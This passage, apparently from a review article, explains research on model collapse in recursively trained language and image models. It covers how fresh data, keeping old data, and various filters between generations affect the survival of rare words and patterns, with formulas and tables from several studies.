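With 10 percent fresh text, the rare word is usually absent, but it has about three copies when it does appear, and the model writes 90 percent of the next text. Raising the share of fresh text to 50 percent makes the word appear more often but with fewer copies, and the model writes only half of the next text. Having fewer copies and a smaller share written by the model both make copying less reliable. More common words are less sensitive to the share of fresh text. For a word that should occur five times, s falls only from 0.90 to 0.85.

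The implied s falls more slowly for Darwin than for the single word, partly because Le's rare words include some that occur several times. The scale also matters, because the first text did not contain all of the source's rare words. If it contained half of them, unscaled shares would give s values of 0.75, 0.58 and 0.43. For Melville, the scaled values are 0.83, 0.79 and 0.80, and rounding could explain the small final rise.

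A value of s measured in one mixture may therefore not hold in another, so it is safer to repeat the random draws for each mixture, as Le did.

Neural networks also benefit from fresh data. In Le's small character-level transformer, 30 percent fresh text raised coverage after six handovers from 0.04 to 0.41. OPT-125m started with what it had learned in pretraining, so its coverage after ten generations was still 0.59 with no fresh text. With 10, 30 and 50 percent fresh text, it was 0.69, 0.81 and 0.89. The model's perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102 with no fresh text, but levelled off at 68, 56 and 52 with those three shares.

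A chain needs more fresh data when its source keeps changing. Le moved a window of 3,000 sentences through the two books so that new vocabulary kept appearing. With a fixed window, about 30 percent fresh data was enough to keep 80 percent of the rare words that an entirely fresh text would cover. With a new window for every generation, it took about 45 percent.

### Keeping the old data

A developer who cannot obtain fresh data can still keep the original data. When Le's trigram models trained on all past texts together, no words were lost (coverage stayed at 1.00 for both books) because the original text remained in the training set. The models still became somewhat worse at predicting human text, with perplexity rising by a factor of 1.3 for Darwin and 1.4 for Melville.

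In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) calculated exactly how the effects of replacing and accumulating data differ in linear regression. The original data are T examples, each with d input numbers and an output equal to a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights and then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with new noise. The next model learns from these.

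If each new dataset replaces the last, the average squared error of model n on the true relation is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

This part of the result comes from earlier work by Dohmatob and others. If the datasets accumulate, the error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When data accumulate, the data from generation i make up only 1/i of the training set, so their noise contributes to the squared error with a weight of 1/i². The sum of these weights never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations are trained. When data are replaced, every generation's noise enters without being scaled down.

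To check whether accumulation helps only because later models train on more data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined a third design, which discards the old data but generates a larger dataset each time, to match the size of the accumulated one. Its error grows roughly as the logarithm of n. With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, the three designs compare as follows:

| Model | Replace | Replace with ever larger datasets | Accumulate |
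|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

More generated data slow the growth of error, but in this model only keeping the old data stops it.

The same contrast appeared when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from random weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with model output raised the loss on held-out stories in every generation, while adding model output to the stories left the loss equal or lower. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they probably contained fewer rare words and constructions than human writing does.

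The same paper reports a more worrying result for rare patterns, from models trained on photographs to generate faces. Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly and the faces became less varied. The models still generated the main differences between people, such as gender, but apparently no longer produced glasses and accessories. A model can thus lose minor features even when its average error stays bounded.

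### When the training budget is fixed

Accumulation requires each model to train on more data than the last, which developers may not be able to afford. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested a compromise in which all original and generated data stay in a pool, but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample from it.

They compared the three designs in five settings: refitting bell curves, smoothing a cloud of points, linear regression, fine-tuning a language model on instructions, and training one on TinyStories. With the fixed budget, the loss on real data was always higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement. It usually levelled off, but with replacement it typically kept growing.

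For refitted bell curves, Kazdan and colleagues also calculated where full accumulation ends. If each generation adds n values, the expected variance settles at a fraction

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of its starting value. That is 98 percent for n = 100 and 84 percent for n = 10. Accumulation does not guarantee this stability if developers select the generated data with a bias, as Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove.

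A levelled-off loss is weak evidence that individual rare words survive. Suppose a word occurs once in the original text and no later model produces it. After nine handovers the pool holds ten texts, and a sample as long as one of them has about a 10 percent chance of containing the word. The word stays in the pool, but most models will not see it. Oversampling the original data, or listing rare items and including them in every sample, would avoid this.

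Kazdan and colleagues also asked whether the amount of real data or its share matters more. They fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 2B once on each of many mixtures of real and generated examples. Both factors had a clear effect, but the number of real examples alone explained more of the variation in loss (R-squared 0.59) than their share alone did (0.34). Adding about a thousand generated examples improved the model when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer, but when there were more, adding generated ones almost always made it worse.

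### Can 1 percent of generated data do harm?

The most pessimistic result concerns mixtures of this kind. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, suppose that a fixed share p of the training data comes from a source whose outputs differ systematically from the truth. For linear regression on n examples in total, with n much larger than d, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

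where c² measures how far the generated data depart from the real relation. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not. Beyond some point a larger dataset no longer helps, and Dohmatob and colleagues define collapse as exactly this. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that the same floor appears when the model learns by a form of gradient descent.

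Dohmatob and colleagues write that as little as 1 percent of generated data can have this effect, and Ott gives their figure as 0.1 percent. The formula contains no threshold, so either number is only an illustration. The size of the floor matters more. With d = 100, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, it takes these values:

| Generated share | Error floor | Dataset size at which sampling error is equally large |
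|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 100 million |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 |

A small share of generated examples does no noticeable harm until the model is already very accurate, when it limits how much further the error can fall. Giving those examples less weight does not remove this limit unless their weight is close to zero.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the theorem. When Dohmatob and colleagues mixed generated children's stories into the training data of GPT-2 models, the loss improved more slowly with dataset size than it did without them. They expected the loss to level off eventually, but the experiment did not show this.

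### Disagreements about facts and about words

Gerstgrasser and Dohmatob appear to contradict each other, yet their formulas are compatible. Take the accumulating regression chain after 100 generations. It has trained on 11,100 examples and has an error of 0.16, while the same number of real examples would give an error of about 0.0009. Whether this chain has collapsed depends on the definition:

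| Definition of collapse | Accumulating chain | Mixture with a fixed generated share |
|---|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | No | No |
| More data no longer reduce the error | Yes | Yes |
| Any increase in error over real data alone | Yes | Yes |

This part of the dispute comes from the competing definitions that *Position* lists, so settling it doesn't require a new experiment. None of the three definitions in the table refers to rare patterns.

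*Position* also makes the factual objection that many well-known studies assume developers delete all earlier data after each generation, which developers do not do in practice. It adds that developers are improving their data and enlarging their collections of both real and generated text. This is a good reason not to treat experiments that replace all the data each generation as forecasts for commercial models. The objection does not apply to the result of Dohmatob and colleagues, who assume a mixture of real and generated data with no deletion. Their result depends on whether the generated share stays above zero and whether the generated data still differ from the real data after filtering.

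Some of the experiments conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an earlier image study by Martínez and others in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated. That study used a different type of model and a much smaller dataset, and nobody has established which difference was responsible. The three papers with optimistic results are also less independent than they look, because Schaeffer is an author of all of them.

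Another open question is how much fresh text people will keep writing. Kazdan and colleagues expect a continuing flow. Le argues that the flow depends on the models, since people who can ask a model have less reason to find things out and write them down. In Le's theory, people either ask the neural model or find out for themselves, whichever leaves them better off. If finding out takes effort worth 30 percent of the value of a right answer and 5 percent of facts change per generation, fresh text settles at about 12 percent of the total, and the neural model is right 70 percent of the time. Le checked this only in simulations of the same theory, not with trained models or real users.

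### Where diffusion models end up

For image generators, recent theory gives the end point of a chain of models as well as a bound on its error. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In practice, the process stops slightly early because the calculation becomes unstable near the end, so a little noise remains in every image.

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that this remainder is enough to make a chain drift, even if every model learns perfectly. The paper assumes that a fixed share α of each training set is fresh data. The chain then converges to a unique distribution, a mixture of blurred versions of the original data. A share α of the mixture has been blurred once, α(1 − α) twice, α(1 − α)² three times, and so on. The average number of blurrings is 1/α, which is ten with 10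 percent fresh data and about three with 30 percent.

Blurring removes fine structure first. Khelifa and colleagues split the distribution into components of increasing fineness, and one blurring multiplies each component by a factor r. The factor is close to 1 for coarse features and smaller for fine ones. Adding up the mixture shows that each component ends at

α · r / [1 − (1 − α)r]

of its original strength. This is the steady-state formula for rare words with α in place of a and r in place of s, multiplied once more by r because fresh data also pass through the blurring. If r is 0.99 for a coarse feature and 0.90 for a fine one, 10 percent fresh data preserve 91 percent of the coarse feature but only 47 percent of the fine one. With 30 percent fresh data, the figures are 97 and 73 percent.

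The result applies to clusters that are narrow or lie close to a larger one. Rare clusters need not be either, so it does not predict that rare patterns always disappear first. In the theory, stopping a little later in each generation removes the accumulated drift if the stopping point approaches the true end. Real models also make learning errors, so a chain stays near the predicted distribution but does not settle exactly on it.

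### Forecasting the risk from single handovers

These formulas describe averages or long-run limits, but someone planning a chain may want to know the chance that a particular rare group will have faded after a few generations. Running hundreds of chains for every possible share of fresh data would answer this, but it would take a great deal of computation. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) found a method that needs less computation for small generative models.

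Every model in their study trains on 128 examples. A fixed number m of these are fresh, and the previous model generated the rest. In some conditions the researchers add random noise to the generated examples before passing them on. They distinguish a rare group from its core, meaning its most typical members. A chain of models fails if, after six rounds of retraining, the core's share of the output is less than half its share in the source.

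The forecast has three parts:

1. Run a few short pilot chains and save their outputs. Use these to build training sets with different numbers of rare examples, train one new model on each, and record how often that model generates rare and core examples.
2. Work out the chance of moving from one number of rare examples to another in a single handover. If a fraction p of the source is rare and a fraction g of the model's output is rare, then without added noise the next number is a draw from Binomial(m, p) plus a draw from Binomial(128 − m, g).
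3. Apply these chances six times, then use the results of the first part to find how often a model with each final number of rare examples fails.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each training set has either enough rare examples or too few. At each handover, a set with enough has a 10 percent chance of being followed by one with too few, and a set with too few has a 70 percent chance of being followed by another with too few. If the first set has enough, the chance of having too few after six handovers is 24 percent. If the final model fails half the time when trained on too few and 5 percent of the time when trained on enough, its overall chance of failure is about 16 percent.

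Zhang and colleagues fixed their forecasts before running the chains to test them. They used ten kinds of generative model on artificial two-dimensional data. For nine of the models, the forecast risk differed from the observed risk by 2.60 to 5.69 percentage points on average. Forecasts that ignored the effect of the added noise on the models were off by 9.45 to 23.50 points.

The tenth, a diffusion model using the DDIM sampling method, was off by 16.38 points. Its outputs kept changing in character from round to round. By round six, 47 percent of its examples on the rare side were outliers, so a model with a given number of rare examples no longer behaved as similar models had in the pilot runs. Cutting the sampling short reduced the error to 4.91 points.

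The researchers also designed a warning test that checks whether the core's share of the rare group is still falling between rounds three and five. They set its limits after seeing the DDIM failure, then tried it on five other kinds of model. All five had forecast errors below 6 points, but only two of the four that the test had classified as stable met every criterion for a successful forecast. The test can detect severe drift like DDIM's but does not reliably identify smaller problems.

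A chain can also avoid being counted as a failure when common examples have replaced rare ones. With 40 fresh examples and noise on all the generated ones, one diffusion model failed in 26 percent of chains when the rare group made up 5 percent of the source, but in only 2.5 percent when it made up 0.6 percent. The lower rate probably reflects the noise rather than better survival. Noise moves common examples into the rare region, and a tiny group needs only a few of them to reach half of its original share, which is enough to avoid a failure.

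The image study shows the same movement more clearly. Zhang and colleagues used a source that was 80 percent pictures of T-shirts and 20 percent pictures of bags. The model generated each image from a compressed code, to which they added noise. They counted a generated bag as typical if a classifier's confidence that it was a bag was at least as high as for the median real bag.

| Noise | Fresh examples out of 128 | Chains that failed | Forecast | Forecast if models simply copied their training proportions |
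|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8 | 42% | 35% | 22% |
| No | 72 | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| Yes | 72 | 35% | 35% | 21% |
| Yes | 112 | 8% | 10% | 5% |

Without noise, 72 fresh images per round kept the risk well below 20 percent. With noise, 72 were not enough to do this, but 112 were. The recommended share of fresh data therefore depends on what happens to the generated data before it reaches the next model. When the researchers used handovers without noise to forecast the noisy chains, they predicted a risk of 9 percent, but the actual risk was 35 percent.

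In the noisy chains with 72 fresh images, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags after six rounds. But typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share, compared with 82 percent without noise. In each round, noise raised the proportion of bags among the images passed on by about 2 percentage points, because the classifier labelled some T-shirts as bags, but it lowered the proportion of typical bags by almost 4 points.

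## What filtering between generations keeps and removes

Developers usually filter a model's output before they train another model on it. Filtering removes text and, unlike fresh data, adds none, so it can increase a rare pattern's share of the training data only by discarding text that lacks the pattern.

A typicality filter keeps outputs that a model rates as probable or that resemble existing text, while a rarity filter favours outputs with uncommon words. A task-based filter keeps outputs that succeed at a task, such as answering a question or passing a software test.

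### How a filter differs from chance

Suppose the teacher produces output x with probability p(x), and the filter accepts x with probability w(x). The next generation then learns from

p(next)(x) = p(x) · w(x) / W

where W is the average acceptance rate over all outputs. Riis uses the same formula for single words, with w as the chance that a text continuing with that word will be accepted.

A filter, unlike sampling drift, pushes a pattern's expected share in the same direction at every handover. If a filter accepts passages with a rare construction 80 percent as often as other passages, and every learner copies perfectly, a construction found in 1 percent of passages falls to about 0.11 percent after ten handovers, and larger samples do not slow the decline.

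The formula also implies that a filter can increase a pattern's share by a factor of at most 1/W in one step, which is 2 for a filter that keeps half of the output and 1.43 for one that keeps 70 percent. If the teacher no longer produces the pattern, p is zero and no filter can bring it back.

### Keeping likely text, or rare words

Le had the trigram models generate 60,000 tokens per generation and used different rules to choose the 30,000 that trained the next model. The table shows the results after twelve generations.

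| Sentences kept | Coverage, Darwin | Coverage, Melville | Growth in perplexity, Darwin | Growth in perplexity, Melville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (30,000 tokens generated) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 7.7 times | 4.1 times |
| A random half | 0.20 | 0.18 | 7.7 times | 4.2 times |
| Likeliest under the current model | 0.24 | 0.21 | 7.9 times | 4.6 times |
| Likeliest under a reference model of human text | 0.02 | 0.01 | 11.2 times | 4.9 times |
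| Closest match to human word sequences | 0.03 | 0.02 | 107.5 times | 34.7 times |
| Richest in rare words | 0.56 | 0.44 | 12.3 times | 7.3 times |

Keeping a random half of a double-sized sample changes nothing, because the result is a sample of the usual size. The reference model and the matching rule both drew on human writing, but they removed nearly every rare word, because typical sentences contain few rare words and the rule favoured typical sentences twelve times in a row.

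The rarity filter kept 56 percent of the rare words for Darwin and 44 percent for Melville, but both chains became worse at predicting human text than the unfiltered ones. Le attributes this to errors around the rare words, which the filter also keeps. Fresh data work better. With 10 percent fresh text and no filter, the Darwin chain kept almost as many rare words, and its perplexity rose much less.

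In the trigram chains, filtering by the current model's own likelihood made little difference. It did far more damage with OPT-125m, which generated 8,000 passages per generation and passed on the 4,000 with the highest average log-probability per token. After ten generations, coverage was 0.05, compared with 0.57 when a random half was passed on. The model's own samples contained 267 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 with the random half. The pretrained weights had protected many rare words in the unfiltered chain, but they did not make up for what was lost through filtering.

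A single unexpected word can get a passage removed if the passage is near the cut-off. If two 64-token passages are equally probable except for one word, which has a probability of 1 in 100 in the first and 1 in 100,000 in the second, the second passage's average log-probability is 0.11 lower.

A filter can also favour less typical text without selecting for rare words. Le cites a 2025 study by Drayson and others, which found that selecting text with a detector of machine-written text could prevent collapse. Such a detector penalises features that models overuse.

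### Selecting text that works

Guo and colleagues took their filter from research on human language. In 2015, Kirby and others reported that languages became degenerate when people only had to learn them and pass them on, but compositional when people also had to communicate.

A letter in *Nature* applied this idea to model collapse. According to Guo and colleagues, it argues that the trade-off between compression and expressiveness in human language explains why models degrade when they learn from their own output. They credit the letter to Shumailov and colleagues, apparently by mistake. One bibliographic record lists it as *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, by Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby, Shangmin Guo and Thomas Griffiths. Another lists *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024) on the same page of the same issue.

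Guo and colleagues imitated the pressure to communicate by having a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, score every passage on three tasks. The tasks tested whether a reader could use the passage to answer questions, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. The next generation was trained on the best-scoring 70 percent of passages or, in a control condition, on a random 70 percent.

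| LLaMA-2-7B chain | Start | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, random 70% | Generation 10, best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between meaning and sentence structure | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy in translating new sentences into logical formulas | 34% | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| Share of regular verb forms | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |
| Variety of constructions (bits) | – | 3.14 | 3.21 | 4.28 |

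The random filter discarded as much text as the task-based one, but its results were not significantly different from those with no filter, so the benefit of task-based filtering came from which passages it kept. Task-based filtering also reduced the decline in irregular forms from 42.7 to 15.3 percent. With it, the chain kept 22,847 of its 28,412 different words, compared with 14,209 without a filter.

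The filtered chain ended with a structure score of 0.48, higher than at the start and higher than the average of 0.43 for three collections of human text. The score had peaked at 0.51 in generation 5, so it may still have been falling slowly. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.5, the filtered chain ended at only 0.39.

### What the larger model brings in

LLaMA-2-13B learned from human text and never trained on the chain's output, so its scores add a little information from outside the chain. When the filter keeps 70 percent of passages, each decision to keep or discard one conveys at most 0.88 bits. For 50,000 passages, that is about 5.5 kilobytes per generation, or roughly two pages of text. Filtering can change which passages the next model trains on, but it cannot restore words and facts that the chain has lost.

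Outside information does not guarantee a good result. Le's reference model, for example, also came from human text, but the filter used it to reward resemblance. Guo and colleagues used their outside information to check whether a passage conveyed its content.

An evaluator might still give higher scores to text that resembles its own. To check this, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Flan-T5-XL, a model from a different family, and the structure score ended at 0.47 instead of 0.48. The evaluators' scores were also only weakly correlated with a passage's similarity to their own output (0.23 for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.11 for Flan-T5-XL).

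This check covers sentence structure but not irregular verbs, where the reason for the benefit is less clear. None of the three tasks requires *wrung* instead of *wringed*, since "She wringed the cloth" answers "What did she do?" equally well. LLaMA-2-13B may give sentences with *wringed* lower scores because it has rarely seen the form, or passages with *wringed* may have other faults. Scoring pairs of passages that differ only in the verb form would help separate these explanations.

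### When the verifier has gaps

Yunzhen Feng and co-authors argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that using verification to select generated data can prevent collapse, and they analyse when this works. One of their tests used Llama-2 to summarise news. Qiao and colleagues describe their method as keeping the outputs that best match the correct data, using measures such as word overlap.

A verifier can improve the data overall while lowering accuracy on exceptions. Suppose 95 percent of a teacher model's verb forms should be regular and 5 percent irregular, and the teacher gets 90 percent of the regular forms and 60 percent of the irregular ones right. The verifier accepts 95 percent of correct regular forms and 20 percent of incorrect ones. But it covers few irregular verbs, so it accepts only half of the correct irregular forms and 80 percent of errors such as *wringed*. Filtering then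 raises overall accuracy from 88.5 to 95.9 percent, while accuracy on irregular verbs falls from 60 to 48 percent.

Qiao and colleagues studied verifiers whose reference data cover only part of the real distribution, such as a hospital that can compare generated records only with its own patients. In their theory, each generation fits a bell curve to all the data so far, generates new values and adds only those closest to a fixed target to the pool. Accumulating data this way without selection keeps most of the variance, but they prove that with selection the mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, even though the original data remain in the pool.

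In a simplified case, the target is the mean itself and the filter keeps the quarter of new values closest to it. About 10 percent of the variance then remains after ten generations and 1.2 percent after a hundred. By the hundredth generation, most of the remaining variance comes from the original data, which make up only 1 percent of the pool. In Qiao and colleagues' simulations, generating more data per round did not prevent the decline.

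In another simulation, the data came from clusters of unequal size. After 200 rounds with 300 values each, the smallest cluster made up 17 percent of the distribution with selection and 21 percent without it. Measuring only this share would have missed most of the damage, because the overall spread fell to 14 percent of its starting value with selection and hardly changed without it.

Qiao and colleagues also trained image generators for ten rounds, with the real images divided unevenly among ten institutions. They measured recall, which reflects how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, recall was 0.48 with random selection and 0.35 when the filter chose images near the centre of a skewed local reference set. Scoring images against references from several institutions raised recall to 0.58, without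 the institutions sharing their raw images.

On photographs of faces, the same local filter did better than random selection, with a recall of 0.46 compared with 0.28. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces share so much structure that even a skewed reference preserves their basic features. Filtering also reduced the damage when they divided the CIFAR-10 images evenly, so the harm depends on what the reference leaves out.

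A similar problem occurred with text. A Llama-2-7B chain whose filter compared outputs only with technology news did worse on other topics than a chain that selected outputs at random.

### When people choose what they like

People who choose which outputs to publish also act as a filter. Damien Ferbach and co-authors study this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), their main result is that repeated curation implicitly optimises a fixed preference. This risks amplifying bias, and real data have a stabilising effect.

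Even a weak preference can have a large effect over several generations. Suppose two phrasings start out equally common, and people accept one 55 percent of the time and the other 45 percent. If each model copies the accepted outputs perfectly, the preferred phrasing makes up 88 percent of cases after ten handovers and 98 percent after twenty. The less popular phrasing may disappear even if it is correct and useful. According to the 2026 paper, people's preferences can also change in response to the models, so what the filtering selects for can drift too.

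### Publishing what is typical or what meets a standard

Riis's second theorem describes where a chain can settle under two kinds of publication. Its models predict each word from the previous n − 1 words, but they can look L words further ahead before publishing. Riis calls a text "n-shallow" if its longer sequences have no structure beyond what its n-word sequences imply.

When models publish text that reflects the existing corpus, with no standard of quality, the only stable texts are n-shallow. Looking ahead then makes no difference, because there is no longer-range structure left to find. When publication requires structure that a short-window model cannot produce, the stable text keeps some of that structure. Riis measures it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the text's longer sequences and those that a short-window model would generate. With s different words, this divergence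 is at most

L · log₂ s bits

The repeating sequence 00110011… reaches this maximum for two symbols and a lookahead of one. A model that predicts each symbol from only the previous one learns that 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, so its output is equivalent to coin flips. In the original sequence, four three-symbol blocks each occur a quarter of the time, while coin flips produce all eight possible blocks equally often. The divergence is log₂(¼ ÷ ⅛), or 1 bit.

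Riis compared the two kinds of publication in a calculation with five symbols, a window of three and a lookahead of two. After 40 generations, the divergence was practically zero without a standard and 2.57 bits with one, out of a possible 4.64. A title inside one graph gives 0.109 instead of 2.57, but that cannot be correct for this run because the absolute differences in probability between the two distributions add up to 1.47. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence must then be at least 1.47²/(2 ln 2), or 1.56 bits.

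The theorem shows less about filters than the contrast suggests. Its second half assumes a standard that demands longer-range structure, so some of that structure unsurprisingly survives. In the calculation, 80 percent of each new text came from a fixed target distribution unrelated to the original text, which is more like adding fresh data from a new source than selecting from a model's own output. The structure that survived came from this target distribution rather than the original text.

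Riis also tried a filter on Conan Doyle's fiction that favoured words that let a trigram model keep using its full two-word context. The model could continue for longer without falling back on shorter contexts, but its text became more repetitive.

### Which rare patterns a task can protect

A task-based filter protects a rare pattern if losing it makes the output fail. If the task is to work out from a passage who gave the parcel to whom, the passage has to distinguish the giver from the recipient, so the filter favours constructions that do this. A software test can likewise preserve an unusual but necessary line of code, even if its probability under a language model is very low.

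Many rare patterns make no difference to the task. Replacing *itinerant* with *travelling* rarely changes the answer to a question, and a summary can omit a rhetorical question without losing the main point. Guo and colleagues' filter did preserve more constructions overall, but they report the variety of constructions in the filtered chain only as a single total, so common constructions could account for much of the benefit.

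Facts need a different kind of check because the three tasks reward clarity and consistency, and a clear, consistent passage can still give someone's old address. A filter that checks passages against current records could reject this one, but the chain would learn the new address only if another passage contained it or someone corrected the text. Le calls a filter "critical" if it tests copies against the world and replaces those that fail. The replacements are then a form of fresh data.

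Even when a task depends on a pattern, filtering may not fully offset its losses. Suppose each new model produces a construction 40 percent less often than its training data did, and the filter keeps 70 percent of passages. Even if the filter accepts every passage that contains the construction, the construction's share after one handover would fall to 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 86 percent, of its previous level. Generating more candidates and keeping a smaller fraction raises this limit and gives very rare patterns more chances to appear.

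Filters for success can also remove text that later models need. Riis points out that failed attempts and intermediate steps can help a model learn to find errors or search for a proof. A filter that accepts only finished proofs discards them, even if they were common in the teacher's output.
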